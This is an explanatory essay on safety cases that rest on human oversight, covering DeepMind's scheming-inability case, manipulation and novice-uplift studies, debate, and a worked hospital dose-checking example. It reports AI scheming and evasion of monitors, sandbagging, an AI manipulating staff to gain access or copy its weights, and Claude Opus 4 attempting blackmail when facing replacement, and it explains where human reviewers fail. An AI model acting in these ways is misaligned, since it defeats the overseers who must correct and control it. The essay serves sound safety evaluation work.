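Phuong and colleagues argue that an AI could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both capabilities. In one stealth test it had to cover its tracks, and in another it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. In most of the awareness tests it had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. From the results, they concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

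The required level of stealth comes from a premise about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." The reasoning is that a company's ordinary checks on its staff have stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging it. If the company oversees an AI comparably, the AI would have to be as good at hiding as those few people to sabotage it. Like Boeing's assumptions about pilots, this premise determines how demanding the rest of the argument has to be. If the people who check the AI's work are easier to fool than DeepMind supposed, an AI with mediocre stealth could be dangerous.

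The argument would fail if the overseers did nothing, so it contains a human-based safety claim. An AI whose work nobody checks does not need stealth, so its poor results on stealth tests would not be reassuring. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a practical consequence in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), using a fictional robotics company that wants Gemini to write its software and hopes to reuse DeepMind's safety case. The company would be buying the AI, but not the oversight at Google that the argument relies on.

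DeepMind's diagram of the argument gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the premise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in DeepMind's paper. It found a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient, which it called an intuitive analogy. DeepMind assumed how its own staff would respond when checking Gemini's work inside the company.

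### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, taking one branch each. They listed defeaters and criticised each other's lists. The team also mapped the wider system, including the people in it, traced possible routes to harm, and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow.

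The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had published it only as research. One would expect an exploratory paper to fall short of that standard, so their findings are more serious for anyone who wants to rely on the argument than for its authors.

People working under ordinary oversight have caused great harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks let the changes through, so nobody had to hide anything.

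The CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage. A saboteur has to design a harmful change that looks harmless, which may be harder than making an honest mistake. But the two cases show that one bad change can be enough, so a scheming AI might have to get past review only once.

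The counter-case on oversight has five grounds. DeepMind had already acknowledged defeaters that overlap with two of them:

| Ground | The reviewers' reasons | Related defeaters that DeepMind had acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has specified the oversight | The paper does not name the people who review the AI's work or can block its actions, or state how fast they could step in or how they would shut it down | None listed |
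| The human baseline lacks evidence | People have caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight | None listed |
| AI differs from human staff | It works faster and on a larger scale, produces more than people can review, and can repeat one flaw across many copies | It may act too fast for overseers, have more opportunities to do harm, or have coding or hacking skills beyond human comprehension |
| Oversight in practice is probably weaker than DeepMind assumed | Checking costs money, reviewers cannot keep up, and people check less as their trust grows | Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially for large volumes of code, and economic incentives may keep it weak |
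| People fail in predictable ways | They suffer from automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, misunderstand what the AI can access, and can fall for manipulation | None listed |

To support the last ground, the reviewers cite one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. If an AI had an independent 35% chance of swaying each of five decisions, and its failures raised no alarm, it would have an 88% chance of swaying at least one, which is a problem for an argument that relies on human judgement as a barrier.

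However, the figure does not show how often DeepMind's staff would miss sabotage. The reviewers do not specify whether real or simulated people made the decisions, and simulated users can be poor substitutes for real ones. A person taking advice is also in a different position from a colleague checking code for faults. Elsewhere, the reviewers treat the same test as weak evidence about stealth, because the result could reflect the model's persuasiveness or the decision-maker's lack of time. The figure is a good reason to doubt the premise, but using it as the miss rate of real overseers would require a large inference.

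DeepMind also acknowledged doubts about its tests, which might be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere. The testers might not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. The human results used for comparison were few and noisy.

The reviewers praised the paper's clear main claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the AI's goals are the right ones, and commended DeepMind for designing thoughtful tests and making them open source. They found the paper more explicit about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They also attributed its gaps to the state of the field as well as to DeepMind. But DeepMind acknowledged these defeaters without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

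The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to a particular environment with specified oversight, so that the argument no longer applies if the developer relaxes that oversight. They also suggest collecting evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform when something is trying to get past them. A developer could have a separate team hide harmful changes in code, then count how many the usual reviewers catch, much as the hospital seeds wrong doses.

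### Manipulation of a developer's staff

An AI that is bad at hiding could still escape oversight by persuading the overseers to relax it. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) propose that a safety case for using a model inside the company that developed it should address manipulation separately from hacking. They count bribery and blackmail, persuasion, and deception as manipulation. For example, an AI that assists with safety research might earn its colleagues' trust over several months, then ask for wider access by arguing that it would speed up their work.

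The framework's example claim is that the model will not copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company. The probability that it does must be at most one in a million per year. The framework has three lines of argument for such a claim.

An inability argument holds that the AI could not manipulate staff even if it tried. The direct evidence is a controlled study in which a model tries to manipulate people in situations like those at the company. Dassanayake and colleagues consider human participants necessary for realism, whereas many other tests of dangerous capabilities don't need them. The study should cover a wide range of people and settings, and compare the model with human manipulators. Testers also have to make sure the model is trying its best. Developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so the testers may need a version without that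 training, or one trained to manipulate.

As an example of a passing result, the framework gives 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the method used earlier for seeded errors, this takes at least 4,603 independent attempts per task without a single success:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9

If each participant faced only one attempt, a set of ten tasks would need about 46,000 people.

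Even that would not be enough to support the claim about copying weights. Suppose the AI made 1,000 attempts a year to manipulate employees and 0.1% of them succeeded. It would succeed about once a year on average, so the claim would hold only if at most one success in a million led to the AI copying its weights. The two figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer has to derive the threshold from the hazard, as the hospital did with its 2% limit.

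The indirect version of the argument uses tests on models instead of tests on people. Its premise is that an AI can manipulate someone only if it can understand its own situation, plan strategically and work out what people believe and want. Researchers have benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks, for each of these capabilities. If the model scores below a set threshold on them, the developer infers that it could not manipulate staff.

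Dassanayake and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence because it assumes the list of capabilities covers every way an attack could work. They also warn that strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The benchmarks also don't measure how likely the employee is to comply. An engineer under pressure to finish a project might grant even a clumsy request for more access because it would save time.

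In 2025, the framework treated inability arguments as suitable for the models of the time. Barrett and colleagues now doubt that these arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could manipulate people but claims that it would not try. If the developer could prove this, the safety case would no longer need a claim about how employees respond. One source of evidence is a honeypot, a simulated workplace in which the AI has an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. It might include a fictional employee who has access to valuable files or a weakness to exploit. Testers count how often the AI attempts manipulation, and whether the attempt would have worked matters less. In one such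 simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of scenarios in which it faced replacement.

The other source is the record of the model's training, which may show that manipulation was penalised and became rarer. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested or trained. Dassanayake and colleagues judge the evidence so far insufficient for a trustworthiness argument about highly capable models, though it can add support to other arguments.

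The remaining line of argument is that safeguards around the AI would prevent manipulation from leading to an unacceptable outcome.

The framework explains how a developer could measure employees' responses but reports no measurements. When the framework appeared, researchers had tested AI persuasion in simple settings but had not tested a model that used manipulation to get people to disable oversight or hand over sensitive data.

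### Experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind has since measured how people respond to an AI that is trying to influence them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the AI for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. The AI's hidden goal was to move the participant towards a particular view. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without those instructions and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison separates the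 effect of the conversation from that of reading one-sided information.

Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, first by making a commitment in principle and then by committing money. These tasks measured behaviour as well as opinion.

The AI could manipulate people when prompted to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries, so a developer with staff in several countries should not assume that a study in one country applies to the others. How often the AI used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds.

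That last result is a problem for developers who want to replace tests on people with tests on models. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of participants, but a model that uses fewer of them may still influence just as many people. Akbulut and colleagues also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it supplied and much less on whether it tailored its message to the individual. A monitor that checks for flattery or threats could easily miss influence that works by supplying facts.

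The study measured people's responses directly, and its earlier results appeared in DeepMind's published safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. But the participants came from crowd-working platforms, and for ethical reasons the researchers could not put them at risk of real harm. The study's measure of success also included people who changed their minds because the AI gave them good reasons.

A claim about DeepMind's own staff would therefore still be an inference. Employees may know more about AI than the participants, which could make them harder to manipulate, but they also talk to the same system every day for months. The sample size is also a limitation, because even if every participant had talked to the AI and none had been influenced, 10,101 people would be enough for only two tasks at the framework's example threshold.

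### How much a model helps novices

A model can also contribute to harm by helping someone who intends it. The hospital's argument holds only if pharmacists succeed at a task, whereas a developer's argument that its model would not help a novice make a weapon holds only if novices fail. Unusually careful study participants would therefore make the hospital's system look safer than it is, while careless or unmotivated participants would do the same for the developer's model.

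In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They derived test tasks from descriptions of possible attacks and linked a model's results on those tasks to the claim that the risk was acceptable. Such results measure the model's performance, so a developer has to infer what a person could do with its help. Since then, two trials in biology have measured what people can do.

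*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants worked either with access to several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or with only the internet. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer tasks in only one condition.

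The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts, who had no language models, on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so those novices were less dangerous than the models' own scores would suggest. Bean and colleagues found the same pattern with medical advice, where patients got less benefit than the models could offer. A developer should be wary of relying on the difference between what a model can do alone and what a novice can do with it, because it depends on people being bad at using AI, and they may improve with practice.

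Answering questions is also different from doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus, with no instructions beyond the goals. 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were turned off. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

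Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They were also somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, people with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

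This trial does not prove that the models gave no dangerous help, because only nine people completed the central tasks and the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Since the developer has the burden of proof, its safety case should allow for the higher figure. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

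The two trials are consistent, because a model can greatly improve a novice's answers without making up for a lack of practical skill. A safety case therefore has to specify which step the novice is expected to fail at. Both trials measured how novices responded to models from 2025. Most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates, who may have been less persistent than someone determined to cause harm. Applying the results to newer models, or to a group with money and some training, would require a further inference.

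### Human judges in a debate

Some proposals would use human judgement much earlier, to train the AI. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical AI that does research inside an AI company slightly better than humans do. It could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results, and people might be unable to tell.

In a debate, a second AI looks for faults in the first one's answer, a human judge decides which AI is right, and training rewards the winner. The debaters usually narrow their dispute step by step until the judge has to settle only one small question. This is meant to make honesty the best way to win, even on subjects the judge could not assess alone.

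The argument has four main claims: training has made the AI good at debating; an AI that is good at debating makes few mistakes; continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use; and the company can tolerate the errors that remain. These claims rest partly on what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input", the assumption that human judges, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions they are asked. If the judges are simulated, the argument also needs the claim that they decide as real people would.

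Judges' overall accuracy is not enough to establish this, because it also matters where they go wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges pick the right side in 90% of disputes. If their mistakes are random, an honest debater wins nine times out of ten on every subject, and training favours honesty. But if the judges are always wrong about statistics, which accounts for a tenth of the disputes, and right about everything else, their overall accuracy is still 90%, yet training rewards the AI for giving wrong answers about statistics. The sketch therefore limits the AI to questions on which people are likely to have less systematic bias.

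In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it has not done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. An AI doing advanced research may have another kind of advantage, because the judge could have the same information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Experiments with people have also revealed obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on a new form of debate designed to make such arguments lose.

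The sketch openly assumes the judges' response and lists this assumption among several that need more research. It expresses doubt that anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. To replace the assumption with a measurement, a developer could have judges settle disputes with known answers, then report the judges' accuracy for each type of question.

### Whether decision-makers understand the case

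The people who approve a system also have to understand the safety case. A good safety case used to be enough evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the review of DeepMind's argument, think this may no longer be true because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands them.

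Under a proposal from August 2026, a decision-maker would make a separate, testable claim that they understand the safety case well enough for the decision at hand. The claim goes in a "Personal Understanding Statement", which covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision instead of an alternative. The decision-maker has to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

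The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The hospital's director, for example, may not need to know how the AI calculates a dose. But a director who doesn't know whether the 2% miss rate came from a trial or an analyst's estimate should not approve the system yet.

Barrett and colleagues devised sample tests, including these:

- The decision-maker explains the oversight argument, without help, to a colleague who has never seen it. The colleague must then be able to restate it.
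- An expert changes one part of the system, such as halving the number of overseers. The decision-maker writes down which claims would become weaker before seeing the expert's answer.
- An expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis. The decision-maker has to find them all without knowing how many there are.

They tried the method on the fictional robotics company. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's experts and decision-makers as they considered using Gemini to write code for robots that work alongside people. The team replaced DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight with specific controls. It also changed the question from whether to deploy the AI to whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence for them.

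Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the case. One was not confident about how overseers would behave when pressed to work quickly. Another was uneasy because the oversight argument seemed so complete, and observed that a polished argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

The trial shows that such tests can be written, but nobody has taken them yet, so whether they identify people who lack understanding is unknown. They would also give only a rough measure. By the formula used for seeded errors, a decision-maker who found all three independent planted errors could still be missing up to 63% of such errors. As in a usability test, a failure would be more informative than a pass, because it would reveal a misunderstanding that the company could correct before making the decision.

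No decision-maker can check every part of a large safety case, so the method lets them rely on other people's understanding if they explain why this is justified. Each explanation is a further claim about people. For example, a chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not say what would justify such a chain. If nobody above the engineers examines the argument independently, everyone who signs will miss any error that the engineers miss.

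## A worked argument, and how a reviewer would attack it

Suppose the hospital adds a second pharmacist and writes out its whole argument. Each claim is followed by the evidence for it and the reason that evidence supports the claim. All the figures are invented.

- Top claim: At most 1 dose in 10,000 reaches a patient dangerously wrong.
  - The AI: Version 3 proposes a dangerous dose at most once in 200.
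    - Evidence: Specialists reviewed version 3's doses for 100,000 past prescriptions and found 460 dangerous ones.
    - Reason: The prescriptions came from the wards that will use the AI, and the specialists had full patient records.
  - The pharmacist: The pharmacist misses at most 10% of these errors.
    - Evidence: In a trial, volunteers missed 4 of 100 seeded errors.
    - Reason: The errors, staff and workload in the trial were like those on the wards.
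  - The second checker: The second checker misses at most 20% of the errors that the pharmacist has missed.
    - Evidence: Other volunteers, working alone, missed 5 of 50 seeded errors.
    - Reason: People check just as well after a colleague has approved a dose, and the errors that reach them are no harder to spot.
  - The lock: No medicine leaves the ward cupboard until both people have approved the dose.
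    - Evidence: Engineers tried 500 times to open the cupboard without both approvals, and failed every time.
    - Reason: The same software controls every cupboard at all hours.

The figures multiply to exactly the hospital's limit:

1/200 × 10% × 20% = 1/10,000

If the errors are independent, each of the three error counts supports its claim with 95% confidence. A reviewer would have the most questions about the lines that begin "Reason". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend stating the conditions behind each step separately, because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's safety case had no such lines and attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why the evidence supported them.

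The reasons matter because the test shows only that volunteers missed 4 of 100 seeded errors, and the hospital needs to claim that the pharmacist misses at most 10% on the wards. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this kind of gap with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour where these planes had fewer holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back and so were missing from the figures. The hospital's test would have the same flaw if its seeded errors came from reports of errors that pharmacists had caught, because it would leave out the errors that nobody caught.

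### Where a reviewer would start

A reviewer can find one fault without looking at any evidence. The top claim covers every dangerous dose, but the claims below it leave out cases where a pharmacist changes a correct dose to a dangerous one. DeepMind's safety case had a similar fault. Its top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm, and the hospital could do either.

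The reviewer then looks for defeaters, of which Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log showing that a cupboard opened after one approval.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example if the specialists disagreed about which doses were dangerous.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the step from it to the claim. The volunteers may really have missed only 4 of 100 errors, but the errors may have been unusually easy.

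In one of their examples, a developer claims that it would take an AI offline within a day of learning that its safety claim was false. Its evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol. The defeater is that staff may not follow the protocol under pressure.

People who have written a safety case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its faults. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers whose goal is to find flaws, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the organisation, and finally from outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. A challenger at the hospital would probably raise at least four doubts.

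### Seeded errors unlike real ones

The errors in the trial may have been too obvious, too frequent or both. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, avoided the first problem by using mistakes the AI had really made. They had 50 licensed US pharmacists check photographs of filled medicine bottles. In 93% of the mistakes, the AI had confused two pills of the same colour and shape, and it never confused pills that differed in both. Someone inventing errors for a trial might swap a white tablet for a red capsule, which would test pharmacists on a mistake this AI did not make. But like Lester, they made the AI's errors far more common than in real use, and they acknowledge the results may not apply where errors are rarer.

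People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness, according to research that Becker and colleagues cite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. If the hospital's miss rate rose in the same proportion as in Wolfe's experiment, the 4% in the trial would become about 17% on the wards, well over the 10% in the argument. Nobody knows whether that proportion holds for dose checking, but the hospital has no grounds for assuming that its miss rate would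 not rise.

The hospital can largely answer this doubt by seeding ordinary work with errors picked at random from the 460 that version 3 has made.

### Volunteers unlike the night shift

Kim and colleagues paid each participant $100 and checked by video call that they had a quiet place to work. Those conditions are reasonable for an experiment on trust, but few hospital pharmacists work in them. The hospital's volunteers may also be keener or less tired than colleagues who did not volunteer.

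The night rota is a more serious problem. After ten o'clock, one on-call doctor approves doses from home, and the cupboard software has a night setting that accepts a single approval. The engineers tested only during the day. This defeater rebuts the claim about the lock, because at night some medicines leave the cupboard after one check.

Suppose a tenth of all doses are approved at night and the doctor misses 10% of dangerous errors, while the two daytime checkers together miss 2%. The overall miss rate is then:

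0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

That lets through 1.4 dangerous doses in every 10,000, which is over the limit. A bigger trial of daytime pharmacists could not resolve this doubt. The hospital would have to test the doctors at home and at night, then make the errors they miss fit within its limit. Or it could switch the AI off at ten o'clock and restrict the top claim to the day.

### A second checker who trusts the first

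The argument assumes that the second checker catches four in five of the errors that reach them. Research on nurses gives strong reasons to doubt this. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

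Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 48% checked the dose.

The benefit of a second check can be small. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given with one checker and 2.12 with two. The second check was associated with 29% fewer errors, whereas the hospital's argument needs it to remove 80% of the errors the first pharmacist misses. If the hospital's second check also removed only 29%, the two pharmacists would together miss 7.1% of dangerous errors, and three or four dangerous doses in every 10,000 would get through. This is only an illustration, because nurses giving medicines and pharmacists approving doses do different work.

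A person may also check the AI less carefully when someone else is checking it too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant. They checked less when they worked in pairs, and in one experiment the two members of a pair together did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

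If the hospital adds a third pharmacist, any one checker should be able to stop a dose, without needing a majority. Epping and colleagues found that combining people's judgements usually reduced errors but increased misses when individuals missed more than half of the targets. Three independent checkers who each missed 60% of the subtlest errors would, by majority vote, miss 65% of them.

The hospital can answer this doubt by changing the procedure as well as the test. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second person check the dose directly against the original order before seeing any of the first person's check. The hospital can then count how many seeded errors get past the pair, as suggested earlier.

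Testing the pair together would also remove a weakness in the arithmetic. The argument contains three numerical claims, each with 95% confidence, and all three have to be true. In the worst case their doubts add up:

100% − (5% + 5% + 5%) = 85%

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this sum for general use, because it is very conservative and largely ignores how an argument is built. But it still shows why the hospital should not write "95% confidence" beside the top claim. With a single test of the pair, there would be only two doubts to add, and the minimum confidence would be 90%.

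### A model updated since the test

All of the argument's error counts come from version 3. If the supplier installed version 4 last month, the hospital has good evidence about a version it no longer uses.

A more accurate AI can make people less careful, so the doubt remains even if version 4 is more accurate, as the supplier may argue. Only new tests that include the pharmacists can settle it. The hospital can keep the problem from going unnoticed by writing the version number into each claim and having its software refuse any other version. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) treats the plan for revising a safety case as part of the case's evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise wanted it to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

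The hospital could simply count how many of these doubts it has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|4 means that the developer has resolved three of four known defeaters. The notation does not show how much confidence is gained by resolving each one, and a careless reviewer could improve the score by listing trivial doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) relates confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number. For the hospital, 3|4 would be a failure if the remaining doubt were about the second checker, because no other part of the argument compensates for it.

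### How much each piece of evidence is worth

A useful way to weigh evidence is to ask how much more expected it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure of this that Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability if the claim is false. The ratio inside the brackets is easier to work with than its logarithm. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much work the evidence took to collect.

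The claim in this example is that the pharmacist misses at most 10% of the AI's errors. For simplicity, the example assumes that the true miss rate on the wards is either 5%, which would make the claim true, or 20%, which would make it false, and that a reviewer initially considers them equally likely. The probabilities for the survey and the training record are guesses, while those for the trial come from the formula for independent errors.

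| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Reviewer's belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists report high trust in the AI | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Everyone has completed the training | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Volunteers missed 4 of 100 seeded errors | 18% | 0.0003% | 57,000 | Over 99.9% |
| The same trial, with a 1 in 10 chance that it was too easy | 16% | 1.8% | 9 | 90% |

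The trust survey counts slightly against the claim, because people who trust an AI more may check it less. The training record gives the claim almost no support. If the hospital makes training compulsory, nearly everyone will complete it whether or not it works. An incomplete record would be more informative. By the same guesses, the probability of an incomplete record is 5% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false, so the reviewer's belief would fall from 50% to 25%.

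The seeded-error trial gives a ratio of 57,000 if taken at face value. The last row allows for the doubt about unrealistic errors by supposing a 1 in 10 chance that volunteers in the trial missed only a quarter as many errors as they would at work, which reduces the ratio to about 9. Adding thousands more errors of the same kind would not raise it, because the same doubt would apply to them. If the hospital used real errors in ordinary work and so cut the chance of an unrepresentative test to 1 in 100, a large enough trial could raise the ratio to about 99.

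For similar reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for new evidence that, given the evidence already collected, would be surprising unless the claim were true. A second trial with the same seeded errors would probably go well whether or not the claim was true. The hospital would learn more by having specialists recheck a sample of the doses that staff approved in ordinary work, because the result would not depend on how realistic the seeded errors are.

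### Why the DeepMind reviewers left out the numbers

The 2026 reviewers of DeepMind's case asked the same question about its tests of stealth and situational awareness. They answered on a verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found that the tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. A model with those abilities could still have failed, for example because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers also did not count the 11 awareness tests as 11 separate pieces of evidence, because nine were variations on one task.

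The two reviewers who did this work found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. The team said it did not report numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and applied to real use. The hospital's table is similarly subjective, since the fall from 57,000 to 9 depends entirely on a guess that the chance of an easy test was 1 in 10.

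Many practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence in general. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. In their own attempt at quantification, a panel of simulated experts, all run on one language model, estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cyberattack argument was real. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, so they do little to counter this scepticism or to help decide which defeater to tackle first.

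Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious doubts they had not quantified. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby let experts answer in words and assign each word a number, such as 0.9 for "confident" and 0.1 for "surprised". If an expert would be confident of seeing the evidence if the claim were true, and surprised to see it if the claim were false, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9.

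For the hospital, the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. If pharmacists missed many errors, a seeded-error test would probably have gone badly, but a completed training record would look much the same.

### Asking less of the pharmacist

Better evidence is only one way to repair the argument. The hospital can also change the system so that safety depends less on people. Suppose it installs a fixed limit for each drug, and the software refuses any dose above it, whatever the AI proposes and the pharmacist approves. If the limits stop nine in ten of the AI's dangerous errors, only five of the 50 in every 10,000 doses still depend on someone noticing:

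1/200 × 1/10 × miss rate ≤ 1/10,000, so miss rate ≤ 20%

By the sample-size formula used earlier, 14 independent seeded errors with no misses would support a miss rate of 20% or less, compared with 149 for the original 2%. The requirement changes quickly with the share of errors that the limits stop:

| Share of dangerous errors stopped | Left in 10,000 doses | Highest acceptable miss rate | Seeded errors needed, with no misses |
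|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2% | 149 |
| 80% | 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 90% | 5 | 20% | 14 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 40% | 6 |
| 98% | 1 | 100% | None |

A miss rate of 20% is also much more believable than 2%, because it is close to what Lester's pharmacists achieved.

The limits could make the second checker unnecessary. If one pharmacist misses no more than 10% of the errors that get past the limits, the hospital lets through at most 1 dangerous dose in 20,000. The hospital can then drop the claim that was hardest to defend. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven strategies for reducing errors.

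The hospital also needs evidence that the limits work, but this is much easier to collect. It can run the software on all 460 dangerous doses that the specialists found, without involving any pharmacists. If the software blocks 430 of them, the claim that it blocks nine in ten is well supported. Goemans and colleagues describe a wider version of this approach, in which simpler systems oversee and safeguard an AI's functions. A table of maximum doses is simple enough for a pharmacist to check line by line.

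### Errors that get past the limit

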